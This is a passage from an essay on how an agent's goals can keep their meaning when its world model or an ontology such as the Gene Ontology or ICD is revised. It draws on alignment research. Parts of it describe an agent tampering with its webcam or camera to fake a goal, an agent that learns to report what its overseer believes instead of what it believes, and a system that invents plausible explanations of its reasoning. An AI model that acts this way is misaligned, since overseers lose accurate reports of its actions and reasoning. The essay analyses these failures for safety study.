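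By this standard, 53 percent of the lists were stable. The share was 71 percent for lists up to 10 years old, 55 percent for those between 10 and 12 years old, and 38 percent for the oldest, which went back 16 years. Many results therefore lasted more than a decade, but "stable" here means only that the new result is still recognisable as coming from the same experiment. Jacobson and colleagues admit that a Jaccard index as low as 0.01 could qualify. The index can be this low partly because the average number of significant terms per list rose from 21 to 110.

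The time between versions matters too. Groß and colleagues compared versions three years apart, and Tomczak and colleagues went back as far as eleven. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* that older evaluations tend to be more optimistic about stability. The ontology may not have become less stable, since the later studies had more years of changes to measure.

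Results can also change suddenly. In *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Chen, Takes and colleagues reanalysed a well-known 2020 study of the human proteins that bind to each protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. The original analysis used annotations from 2017. The reanalysis compared only the top 20 terms for each of 17 viral proteins, so that growth in the number of significant terms couldn't lower the Jaccard index, which measures overlap. The median index was 0.60 between 2017 and 2020, and 0.38 between 2017 and 2023. For the protein Nsp2, 19 of the 20 terms from 2017 were still in the top 20 in 2020, but only 4 were in 2023. For the protein N, 14 were in the top 20 in 2020 and 16 in 2023, so some of the lost terms had come back.

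### Changes to concepts and changes to facts

A new release can change both the concepts in the ontology and the facts in the annotations. When the verdict on a goal changes, the goal's owner needs to know which of these caused it. If the farmer's pond has lost fish, the goal should no longer be met, but if someone has redefined "fish", the translation may need repair.

Pitarch and colleagues point out that evaluations often fail to separate the effects of changes in the annotations from those of changes in the ontology. Where researchers did separate them, which mattered more depended on the data. In Tomczak and colleagues' analyses, old annotations harmed the results more than an old ontology did. Groß and colleagues also found that annotations mattered more for rodents, where the Dice index, which is lower when results overlap less, was 0.50 with only the annotations changed and 0.84 with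 only the ontology changed. For primates, the ontology mattered more, with an index of 0.97 when only the annotations changed and 0.70 when only the ontology changed.

In *GOMMA*, Kirsten, Gross and colleagues (2011) show that revising the ontology alone can change a result. They kept a list of genes and its annotations fixed and replaced the September 2009 ontology with the March 2011 version. One of the three significant molecular functions, "transcription regulator activity", was no longer significant. Editors had moved a large term from under it to another part of the hierarchy, so the number of annotations it inherited fell from about 1,150 to 440.

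Three other functions became significant, including "water binding" and "ice binding", although the editors had not changed that part of the ontology. Kirsten and colleagues suggest that changes elsewhere had reduced the total number of annotated genes, which is an input to every p-value. Someone who rechecked only the edited concepts would have missed these new results.

### Agreement with the past or with known biology

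When a revision changes a conclusion, the new conclusion may be better. Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues tested for this in *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation* (2013), using a case where they knew the answer. Glioblastoma is a brain tumour with unusually many blood vessels, so "angiogenesis", the growth of blood vessels, should be significant for genes that are overactive in it. They ran the same data through a version of the Gene Ontology from each year.

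The p-value for angiogenesis fell from 0.024 in 2007 to about 1 in 100 million in 2012. Clarke and colleagues describe this as a drop of nearly five orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by more than six. Even after a strict correction for the number of terms tested, the 2012 p-value was 0.000063. The improvement came mainly from new annotations.

None of the ten most significant terms in 2006 was among the ten most significant in 2012, so the old result had disappeared if terms had to match exactly. But the test with a known answer showed that the ontology and its annotations had become better at describing the tumour. Some of the new terms were more specific versions of old ones, such as "regulation of transmission of nerve impulse" in place of "transmission of nerve impulse".

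This is one term and one set of data, and Clarke and colleagues don't claim more. They also didn't choose a term that should *not* be significant. Jacobson and colleagues found that results generally gain significant terms over time, so a correct term could become significant as part of a general rise that includes irrelevant ones. Some expected terms also don't appear. Biologists have linked cancer to faulty control of the cell cycle since the 1960s, but Tomczak and colleagues found that "cell cycle" became significant for pancreatic cancer and not for lung cancer.

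### A test for a translated goal

The farmer can borrow from these studies. Suppose the trade body has moved eels out of "fish", and the new model counts adult fish and fry separately. The old goal was "at least 100 fish". Two proposed translations are "at least 100 adult fish" and "at least 100 adult fish and adult eels in total".

The farmer first needs fixed cases, which are descriptions of particular ponds with the farmer's own verdict on each. The descriptions should give species and ages so that someone can classify each case under either ontology.

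| Pond | Farmer's verdict | At least 100 adult fish | At least 100 adult fish and eels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 adult carp | Met | Met | Met |
| 90 adult carp, 20 adult eels | Met | **Not met** | Met |
| 40 adult carp, 150 frogs | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 60 adult carp, 70 carp fry | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The first translation fails on the second pond. The last two ponds are included because a goal that every pond satisfied would pass the tests on the first two. The fourth pond also shows why the verdicts should come from the farmer, since copying them from the old program would have preserved a mistake. The old program would have counted 130 fish and declared the goal met, but the farmer, when asked, decides that fry don't count because most of them die.

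If the program's report changes after an upgrade, the farmer should vary one component at a time, running last week's count with the new concepts and then this week's count with the old ones. The farmer should also run both changes together, because their effects may not add up. Groß and colleagues' primate result had a Dice index of 0.70 when only the ontology changed, but 0.81 when the ontology and annotations both changed. Some combinations are impossible. For example, annotations to "response to interferon-gamma" can't be used with a 2004 ontology, which lacks that term. Jacobson and colleagues always paired an ontology with annotations from about the same date, which is closer to what a biologist would have had at the time.

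A test of a revision has to keep everything else fixed, including the set of genes used for comparison. Bora and colleagues got 207 significant results when they compared a gene list with the genes their experiment could detect. When they compared it with all annotated genes, they got another 601, which they consider false. The test cases should also use permanent identifiers, because gene names can change. On one widely used gene chip, 14 percent of the names changed in eight years.

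The farmer should choose a tolerance before seeing the results. Otherwise someone could quote 0.875 to make the rodent result look stable, or 0.35 to make it look unstable. The right tolerance depends on the goal. The farmer might accept a few wrong verdicts on ponds with 98 or 99 fish, but none that would leave a pond empty.

It also helps to work out what a useless translation would score, as Jacobson and colleagues did with unrelated gene lists. If 90 of 100 ponds meet the goal, a translation that counts every pond as meeting it will be right 90 percent of the time. Even a perfect score on 100 ponds is limited evidence, because a translation that is wrong for 3 percent of ponds would still pass all 100, if they were chosen at random, about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

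Hospitals could require such a test. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks any analysis across two versions of a terminology until someone has validated it, and reports no known system that treats terminology updates this way. A strict gate could delay adoption of a better terminology, and validation needs clinical expertise that software teams often lack.

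The test also requires knowing which version of the ontology produced the old conclusion. The COVID-19 study that Chen and colleagues reanalysed reported its software version but not which version of the Gene Ontology it used. Abassi, Nedwed and Marini (2026), in *EMMA*, offer a program that automatically attaches this information to each result, though it can only record the version if the underlying database provides it.

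### Failures the test would miss

A known verdict can be wrong. Tomczak and colleagues describe a study that found a pattern of interferon-related genes in tuberculosis and proposed using some of them to diagnose it. Later work showed that the genes were not specific to the disease. If someone had made that diagnosis a fixed test case, a correct translation would have failed it.

The cases may also leave something out. The angiogenesis test doesn't check terms for digestion, and a farmer who never thought of lampreys won't include a pond with lampreys among the cases. If the translator keeps adjusting the goal until it passes every case, passing is no longer evidence that the goal will work for other ponds, so the farmer should hold some cases back for a final check.

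A conclusion that survives one release can fail in the next, as the Nsp2 result shows. Comparing two dates can also miss changes between them. Jacobson and colleagues found that a human heart muscle gene repeatedly gained and lost its annotation for programmed cell death in 2007 and 2008, so whether a goal that used that annotation was judged to be met could have depended on the month.

Two meanings of a goal can agree on every available case. In de Blanc's four-cell corridor, the third cell from the door was also the cell next to the charger. No amount of testing in that corridor could have shown the owner which meaning the program would preserve in a longer corridor.

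## Avoiding translation: fixed models, sensory goals and concepts that survive revision

No set of test cases can guarantee that a translated goal has kept its meaning, so it would be better to avoid translation. An agent could keep its world model fixed. Its owner could state the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. Or the owner could look for concepts that any good model must contain.

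### An agent that keeps its old model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI safety website, considers an agent that can't replace its first ontology. Its example is a diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

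Programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them could build an agent whose every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent scores a possible future by counting the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. It gives more weight to universes that have correctly predicted its webcam images, and chooses the action with the highest expected count. The count is always well defined because the agent can't consider a universe that isn't made of atoms.

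Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. So it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, where it thinks the real carbon is. Arbital's article says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make a diamond in our world unless it thought this would somehow affect the world outside. It would behave like an agent that believes in quantum physics but doesn't care what happens in a quantum universe.

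*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* reproduces a 2011 typology in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible outcomes of an ontological crisis by danger. He thought the worst was a goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. One reader replied that an agent never has a crisis if its designers write its hypotheses and its goal in the same ontology. The agent can't abandon that ontology, so it either becomes more and more confused or explains new evidence in the old terms, and its goal applies throughout.

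That is correct, and the atomic agent is an example. But the reader conceded that the goal may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended, which is what they cared about. An undefined goal might at least stop the program, whereas the atomic agent keeps competently pursuing something that doesn't exist.

According to a critical comment on the Arbital page, the problem is an artifact of the example. Nobody, on this view, would sensibly specify a whole world model by hand and then define diamond in it, and an agent that had learned a concept from experience could relearn it the same way under a new theory. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions of carbon, but it doesn't justify a fixed model, because an agent that relearns its concepts doesn't keep the old ones.

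Keeping the agent's physics fixed would not be enough to protect its goal. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would look for more efficient ways to represent both. According to Arbital's article, such changes would probably disrupt a goal long before the agent discovered any new physics.

People who use published ontologies also keep old releases, which works well if their data stay the same but badly if new data keep arriving. A biologist who reruns a 2015 analysis with the same gene list and ontology release will get the 2015 answer. But after the US switch to ICD-10-CM, an insurer that kept its rules in ICD-9-CM would have had to convert each new claim back into the old codes. Unlike the hospital with the amiodarone reminder, which translated neither its rule nor its data, the insurer would have translated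 its data to avoid translating its goal, much as the atomic agent converts quantum evidence into atoms.

The insurer has one advantage over the atomic agent. It knows that its codes are out of date, so it can set aside the claims that fit none of them. The agent cannot represent the possibility that its ontology is wrong.

### A goal about what the sensors report

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, can change its model of the world without translating its goal. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, both numbers. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate those numbers in response to its actions. It favours the programs that have predicted correctly so far, and picks the action it expects to bring the most future reward. One program might simulate atoms and another quantum fields, but both output a predicted reward, so AIXI can always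 compare them.

The farmer could do something similar by installing an underwater camera that counts fish and giving the program the goal of keeping the camera's count at 100 or more. The trade body could then reclassify eels without affecting the goal, as long as nobody updated the camera's software to match.

De Blanc considered this approach and rejected it because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Arbital's article makes the same point with the example of AIXI given the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds. AIXI can build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it those pictures. Similarly, the farmer's program could hang a poster of 120 carp in front of the camera. A better world model would make this more likely, because it would describe more accurately how the camera works.

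It is difficult to give AIXI a goal about anything beyond its sensory signal, because only the output of each hypothesis has a known meaning. Even if the best hypothesis contains a perfect model of every atom, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Arbital's article describes a hypothetical program that predicts the webcam images by simulating a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and works out the predictions. To count the diamonds, someone would have to find that civilisation inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would help only if it had thought about diamonds.

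Signals can also change meaning. A promise to reduce the *reported* number of pneumonia deaths is a goal about a signal, and the switch to ICD-10 could have met it without preventing any deaths. A goal about the pixels of one camera becomes useless if the farmer replaces the camera with sonar.

A compromise is to make the goal about whatever causes the signal. Arbital's article suggests limiting the agent to causal models, so that a program could search each new model for the cause of its pictures of diamonds. Alternatively, the program could search by description, looking for things made of six of one kind of part, close to six each of two other kinds, and checking whether each was bonded to four others like it in a tetrahedron. The program could repeat this search after every revision without knowing in advance how the new model would represent carbon.

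Both searches depend on the new model representing diamond in a recognisable way. It might not, since a causal model could make its predictions by simulating a quite different program. The owner would need to know which concepts any good model must include.

### Concepts that a good model can't do without

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical answer for one class of models. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as detailed measurements of the air at opposite ends of a room. Each agent explains the observations with its own latent variables, quantities that a model uses but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob has chosen. If Alice is an agent before it revises its model and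 Bob is the same agent afterwards, they are also asking which goals will survive the revision.

The answer involves two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observations are independent of each other once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

In other words, Λ accounts for everything that the two observations have in common. The other condition, *redundancy*, is that each observation is enough to work out Λ without the other:

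*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Here *H*(Λ | *X*) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*. A latent variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

Temperature satisfies both redundancy and mediation. In a gas that has settled down in a closed container, any region with plenty of molecules gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between distant regions, because collisions quickly scramble everything else. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region reveals almost nothing about a distant one. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, since any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it, but it may not mediate, because the patches may also share other things, such as the lighting.

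The main theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. To see why, suppose that two values of Λ′, say "hot" and "cold", were both possible for some fixed value of Λ. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *X*₁ would sometimes indicate "hot" while *X*₂ indicated "cold". But by redundancy, they always indicate the same value, so only one value of Λ′ is possible for each value of Λ.

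If Alice's latent is natural, she can therefore calculate it from any latent of Bob's that accounts for the connection between the observations. No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁ alone. By the same reasoning it must also be a function of *X*₂ alone, so it must satisfy the redundancy condition.

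A goal can survive a change of model if separate parts of the world each reveal the old concept (redundancy) and the new model explains why those parts agree (mediation). The programmer of de Blanc's temperature agent could have defined temperature, without mentioning atoms, as the quantity that measurements of any two distant parts of the air agree on. A quantum model that explained this agreement would have to contain that quantity in some form. The definition would fail in a room with a heater at one end, because the measurements would disagree.

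### Two thousand flips of a coin

Observations rarely determine anything exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if it didn't allow for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each batch. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median is the more common result.

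The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant. The first batch determines it, but the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so for about 6 percent of coins the second batch can't show which side came up more often in the first.

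In this setting the theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

*H*(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The bias therefore almost determines the median. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. The two batches have different medians less than 2 percent of the time.

Suppose a gambler's program aims to bet on whichever side of a coin usually wins, and it replaces the concept of the coin's bias with a physical model of the coin's shape and centre of mass. As long as the new model explains why one batch of flips resembles the other, the program can calculate the winning side from it. It couldn't do this for a goal that depended on the exact sequence of the first 1,000 flips, because the second batch contains no trace of that sequence and a good model can leave it out.

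The error bound also depends on how the owner divides up the evidence. It grows with the number of observations, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

The theorem proves that a function from the new model to the old concept exists, but doesn't supply it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work hard to find out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents therefore don't quite avoid translation, but they identify cases where a correct translation must exist, which de Blanc's mapping between models can't guarantee.

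### When the models make different predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observations, but an agent usually replaces its model because the old one made wrong predictions. This is the most serious difficulty in applying the theorem to an ontological crisis. The theorem can sometimes still apply, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observations in question. For example, classical physics was badly wrong about the light that hot objects give off, but it was right about most of what people do with thermometers.

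Approximate agreement is not enough, however. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research project, gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out another million. One agent is almost sure the output is a copy of the input, and the other is almost sure the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. By the Kullback-Leibler measure that de Blanc used, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which seems small beside a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty, so a goal about the message would have no meaning for the second agent.

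Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a single short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up a whole subject, and probably should. This seems right for the channel, since an agent that learns the channel is broken has learned that there is no message. The post also offers a partial repair that constructs the latents differently. The two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the observations.

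*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes this as the main remaining loophole and notes that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. For the channel, one transmission would be enough. But an agent in an ontological crisis has often just done the experiment and found that its old model was wrong. The theorem can protect goals about the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly, though there may be nothing to protect in the parts it got wrong.

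Later work has tried to weaken the redundancy condition. A more lenient version only requires that, once one observation is known, the other adds no information about the latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued that whenever a latent nearly meets this condition, another one nearly meets the strict condition. Other researchers found an invalid step in the proof. In August 2026 Lorell produced a new proof with the help of language models and checked it with the proof checker Lean. That proof allowed the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771, which would turn a hundredth of a bit into almost 18 bits. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

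*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory, which handles many concepts at once and attaches each to the group of observations it helps explain. In the ideal case, two models agree on each concept taken together with the broader concepts above it. Two models of the farmer's valley might divide a fish shortage differently between "this pond" and "the whole valley", but they would agree on the two combined. A goal about the pond alone could therefore still be ambiguous.

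John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) lists further gaps. Natural latents indicate what information a model has to carry, but not how the model should represent it. They may also indicate which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the relation between the pressure and temperature of a gas, without giving the law. To plan, an agent needs such laws as well as a way to find its goal in the new model.

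A commenter on that post raised the more basic objection that many of the concepts people value depend on having a human mind. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for people but not for an AI. The theorem suggests a partial reply. If the two halves of a large audience laugh at the same jokes, any model that explains this must contain some information about what the audience finds funny. But that information is about when people laugh, and someone who wants an AI to value humour may want it to appreciate jokes that nobody in the audience understood.

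### Why some revisions are easier than others

In a 2016 Tartu thesis on the ontology identification problem, Rao Pärnpuu divided changes in granularity (level of detail) into three types of increasing difficulty, and changes of context into two types.

| Type of change | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | A bridge law, which links a concept in one theory to a concept in the other |
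| Multiple realizability | Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain | More facts, and sometimes an understanding of the theory |
| Incommensurability | Newton's concept of mass gives way to Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | An agent that drives people to work learns how big the universe is | A way to tell whether the wider setting matters to the goal |
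| Social context | "Person" comes to include people who were slaves | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

Pärnpuu expects most real cases to involve several types at once, and he doesn't claim that the boundaries are sharp. The division is still useful for judging how much natural latents could help.

They handle multiple realizability easily, because a function can send many new states to one old concept, just as many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. They may also work for incommensurable theories, which Pärnpuu considered the hardest type. He follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that the concepts of two such theories may have no logical relation and share only their evidence. But the theorem requires only shared evidence. Astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of either of its moons Io and Callisto, and Einstein's theory has to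 explain why the two answers match. A goal that depends on Jupiter's mass should therefore survive the change to Einstein's theory, although a goal about objects near the speed of light might not.

Natural latents are much less help with context. The agent that drives people to work still has the concepts of a person and a job after it learns some astronomy, but one car journey now looks negligible. Pärnpuu answers that the owner only ever meant the goal to apply to human society. With social concepts, an agent could learn from speech and behaviour exactly who counted as a person in a slave-owning society, but the concept people used is not necessarily the one the agent ought to act on.

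### Which hand-built concepts might qualify

Nobody seems to have tested whether the concepts of Cyc, the Gene Ontology or the other projects meet these conditions, so any answer is an inference. A rough test for redundancy is whether two people who had never seen the ontology would reach the same answer from different evidence.

Amiodarone passes the test of being recognisable from different evidence, since two chemists with different tablets would find the same molecule. The hospital's code for it fails, because chemists can't find out whether the code is 40 or 7099 by analysing a tablet. Stroke probably passes in most cases, as one doctor could recognise it from a brain scan and another from the patient's sudden symptoms. Neither could tell from this evidence which chapter of the ICD it belongs to, so a target for strokes would be safer than a target for diseases of the nervous system.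 Pneumonia also does well as a disease, but whether it counts as the "underlying cause of death" depends on selection rules that can't be learned from an X-ray.

A fin or a photograph would identify an eel in the farmer's pond, but neither would show whether the trade body counts eels as fish, since that decision was about prices.

Cyc's certainty factors fail badly because each was one person's guess, which no one could recover from a second source. TypicalPerson is a less obvious case. No such person exists, but the average temperature people find comfortable would be nearly the same in two large groups, just as the median was nearly always the same in two batches of flips. The clinic could have kept that average as its goal after the frame disappeared.

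Editors can still remove a concept that passes the test. Two laboratory methods could each detect the acetylation of histone H2A, yet the Gene Ontology's editors retired their term for it. The theorem applies to models that have to explain observations, whereas an ontology's editors can leave out anything that doesn't suit their purpose. A biologist could expect to find the reaction in any detailed model of the cell, but not necessarily under the same identifier or in the same branch of an ontology.

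A concept can also pass the test but be wrong for the goal. Wikidata's editors had mixed together two meanings of "gene", the DNA sequence and the physical molecule. Two leaves from the same rare plant have almost identical sequences but no molecules in common, so the sequence is the meaning that passes. An owner who wanted to save the plant itself would need the molecule meaning, even though it is less likely to survive a revision.

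## What differs when an agent revises its own concepts

People who repaired goals after a revision could usually find out what the goal was for. For example, someone who wants to save a rare plant, and not just its DNA sequence, can tell an editor so. An agent that revises its own world model may have only the written goal to work from.

Some differences favour the agent. It could keep its old model and run both models on the same evidence, which is double coding with little extra work. It also needs its concepts only for its own goals. The trade body moved eels out of the fish category to suit buyers, but the farmer's program could privately go on counting them as fish. Running both models would show the program where their classifications differ, but not which classification the farmer would want.

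### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to restate its goal could ask its programmers. Arbital points out that its instructions would then have to specify who the programmers are, which relies on another concept. If the instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent now finds only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

This could happen without any new physics. Suppose the farmer's program must direct its questions to "the owner of the pond", and a new ontology replaces "owner" with "landowner" and "licence holder". If the farmer rents the land, these are different people, and the program can't ask which of them to consult because it no longer knows whom to ask. The farmer could give it a telephone number instead, which would still work after any change of ontology. But a number is only a signal, like the underwater camera's count, and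 the program would accept answers from anyone who answered the phone.

The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because a face, a voice and a signature all identify the farmer who wrote the goal. An agent would probably lose track of many other concepts in the goal before it lost track of the farmer.

An agent that can ask for help would still have to know when to ask. De Blanc's agent would walk to the fourth cell without doubting that its owner meant this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can earn high rewards even where some mistakes are permanent, but the proof relies on a measure of how similar two states are. That measure is defined over the states of a particular model, so when the model changes, the measure needs translating as well as the goal.

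The farmer's answer will also depend on how the agent describes what it has found. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an agent honest if it reports whatever it considers most probable. They prove that training based only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee that the agent will be honest, even when all the feedback is correct.

One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. It could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer would believe. Training can't distinguish these two behaviors as long as the engineer is right, because they produce the same answers. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Similarly, an agent that learned to predict a farmer's beliefs would be useless as an adviser on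 a new ontology, because it would tell the farmer only what the farmer would have concluded without it.

The theorem rules out certainty, but such training might still often work. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables. They leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

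### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Facts alone can't settle some of the questions that arise when an agent revises its concepts. Arbital's diamond maximizer starts with a theory in which all carbon atoms are alike. It then learns about neutrons, and that most carbon atoms have six while carbon-14 has eight. Both kinds form the same bonds. The agent may know everything relevant about the atom and still not know whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The answer depends on why someone wanted diamonds. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so it would be a poor choice for a ring but might do for a scientific instrument.

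Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. "Person" causes no difficulty as long as an agent's model contains whole human minds and nothing similar. Once the agent describes minds in terms of their parts, it finds that chimpanzees share many of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language, the ability to put one sentence inside another, but they can plan and feel empathy. A definition of "person" that requires only planning and empathy includes them, but one that also requires recursive language does not. Both definitions fit typical adults, whom the old concept mostly covered. The choice between them decides whether a goal to harm no person protects chimpanzees, and may decide whether it protects babies, who can't yet use language.

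Editorial committees also make decisions like this. The Gene Ontology's editors decided what their ontology was for when they excluded *negative regulation of necrotic cell death*. But they published the decision, and a heart surgeon who disagrees can keep using the concept under another name. Neurologists could object to the classification of stroke for decades, and they got the change they wanted in ICD-11. By contrast, an agent that decided chimpanzees were not persons could act on that decision the same day, before anyone knew about it.

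Sometimes an agent can avoid deciding whether a concept covers an unclear case. It could make its diamonds from carbon-12, which is about 99 percent of natural carbon, and leave chimpanzees alone in case they count. This works when clear cases are common or when caution does little harm. It doesn't help if the agent has to choose between a drug trial on chimpanzees and a delay in which people would die.

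### A goal that is wrong in 1 percent of states

A statistician can often tolerate a slightly faulty translation because the errors have little effect on an average. But an agent that looks for the best state may choose one that appears best only because of those errors.

Suppose the farmer's program can bring the pond into any of 1,000 states, and the farmer scores each state by its number of adult carp. The translated goal gives the correct score for 990 of the states, with ten states at each score from 0 to 98. Each of the other ten states has no carp, only 100 large tadpoles, which the new model misclassifies as adult fish. The table shows the average result of three ways to choose a state.

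| How the program chooses | Score under the translated goal | Farmer's score |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 states | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| At random from states that score at least 90 | 94.6 | 84.6 |
| The highest score | 100 | 0 |

A statistician averaging over every state would also get the first row, with an error of one fish. The program that maximises the score fills the pond with tadpoles, although 98 carp were possible. Errors in the other direction would hardly matter, because if the translated goal gave a score of 0 to the ten states with 98 carp, the program would choose one with 97.

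A translation can therefore look accurate in ordinary use and still fail. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a program's outputs have an average quality of 0.743, and better outputs tend to get higher scores. But the highest score goes to an output with a quality of only 0.4, which the program normally produces 2 percent of the time. Thirty random test cases would miss that output about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

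Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a worst case for an agent that sees the wrong reward in some states. At most two states out of 1,000 have wrong rewards, yet an agent that maximises the reward it sees loses 0.999 of a possible 1. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence of what its designers want can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which states have wrong rewards.

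They also analyse the method in the table's middle row, called quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among states above some threshold. If a share *e* of the states is wrong, the best threshold for their guarantee is 1 − √*e*, and the agent loses at most

1 − (1 − √*e*)².

For *e* = 0.01, the threshold is 0.9 and the loss is at most 0.19. For *e* = 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.06. The guarantee requires that high-scoring states are common and that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks.

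Someone also has to estimate how many states are wrong to set the threshold, which is difficult when the goal's ontology has just changed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also objects that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself. An agent that revises its own concepts might also revise how it chooses actions.

Everitt and colleagues found that an agent does better when it can learn about a state from many other states, because a majority of accurate reports can outweigh the misleading ones. This works for a faulty sensor, which misleads the agent only in certain places. A mistranslated goal would lead to the same mistake about tadpoles wherever the agent was, so more reports would not correct it. It would be more useful for the program to describe the pond to the farmer before creating it.

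The harm from optimising a faulty measure depends on the size of its rare errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which further optimisation becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the real goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than one that knows nothing about the goal, unless the goal's specification is enormously detailed. A less capable agent can still do some good with a less detailed specification, because it can't reach the worst states.

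People also exploit errors in targets. A clinic might overuse the "benign" code for blood in the urine to earn a bonus. But doctors have other motives and limited time, and they would notice if a result met the target but wasn't what was wanted. The harm that translation errors did in hospital statistics is therefore probably a poor guide to the harm they would do in a powerful agent.

### Concepts without labels or a change log

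All five hand-built projects give their concepts names and identifiers, so people can look up what changed. A neural network has no entry for "eel". Whatever it has learned about eels is spread over many numerical weights, and further training adjusts them without recording which concepts it affected. A developer can save every version, as SNOMED CT does with its dated releases, but comparing two versions would show that millions of numbers had changed, not that the network had stopped classifying eels as fish.

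An agent's changes to its own concepts would matter less if learned models ended up with the same concepts as people. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that language models have begun to learn a conceptual structure that human brains share across languages. The study looked for similarities more than differences and leaves more complex concepts to future work.

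*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and 21 language models draw on to give abstract words their meaning. The best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people's, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since overtaken, but all 21 showed the same pattern.

These results suggest that a goal about fish is safer than one about fairness, but they don't directly measure whether a goal would survive when an agent revises its concepts. A person and a model could associate "harm" with different experiences and still agree about which acts are harmful, or they could have similar associations and disagree about a hard case.

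An agent can also split a concept by changing the world. In an example from *The Specification Trap* (2025), developers train a system to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Later systems can invent clear explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. "Transparency" could now mean a clear explanation or a true one, and the original training doesn't determine which, because nobody had needed to distinguish them.

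### What a finite set of human answers can establish

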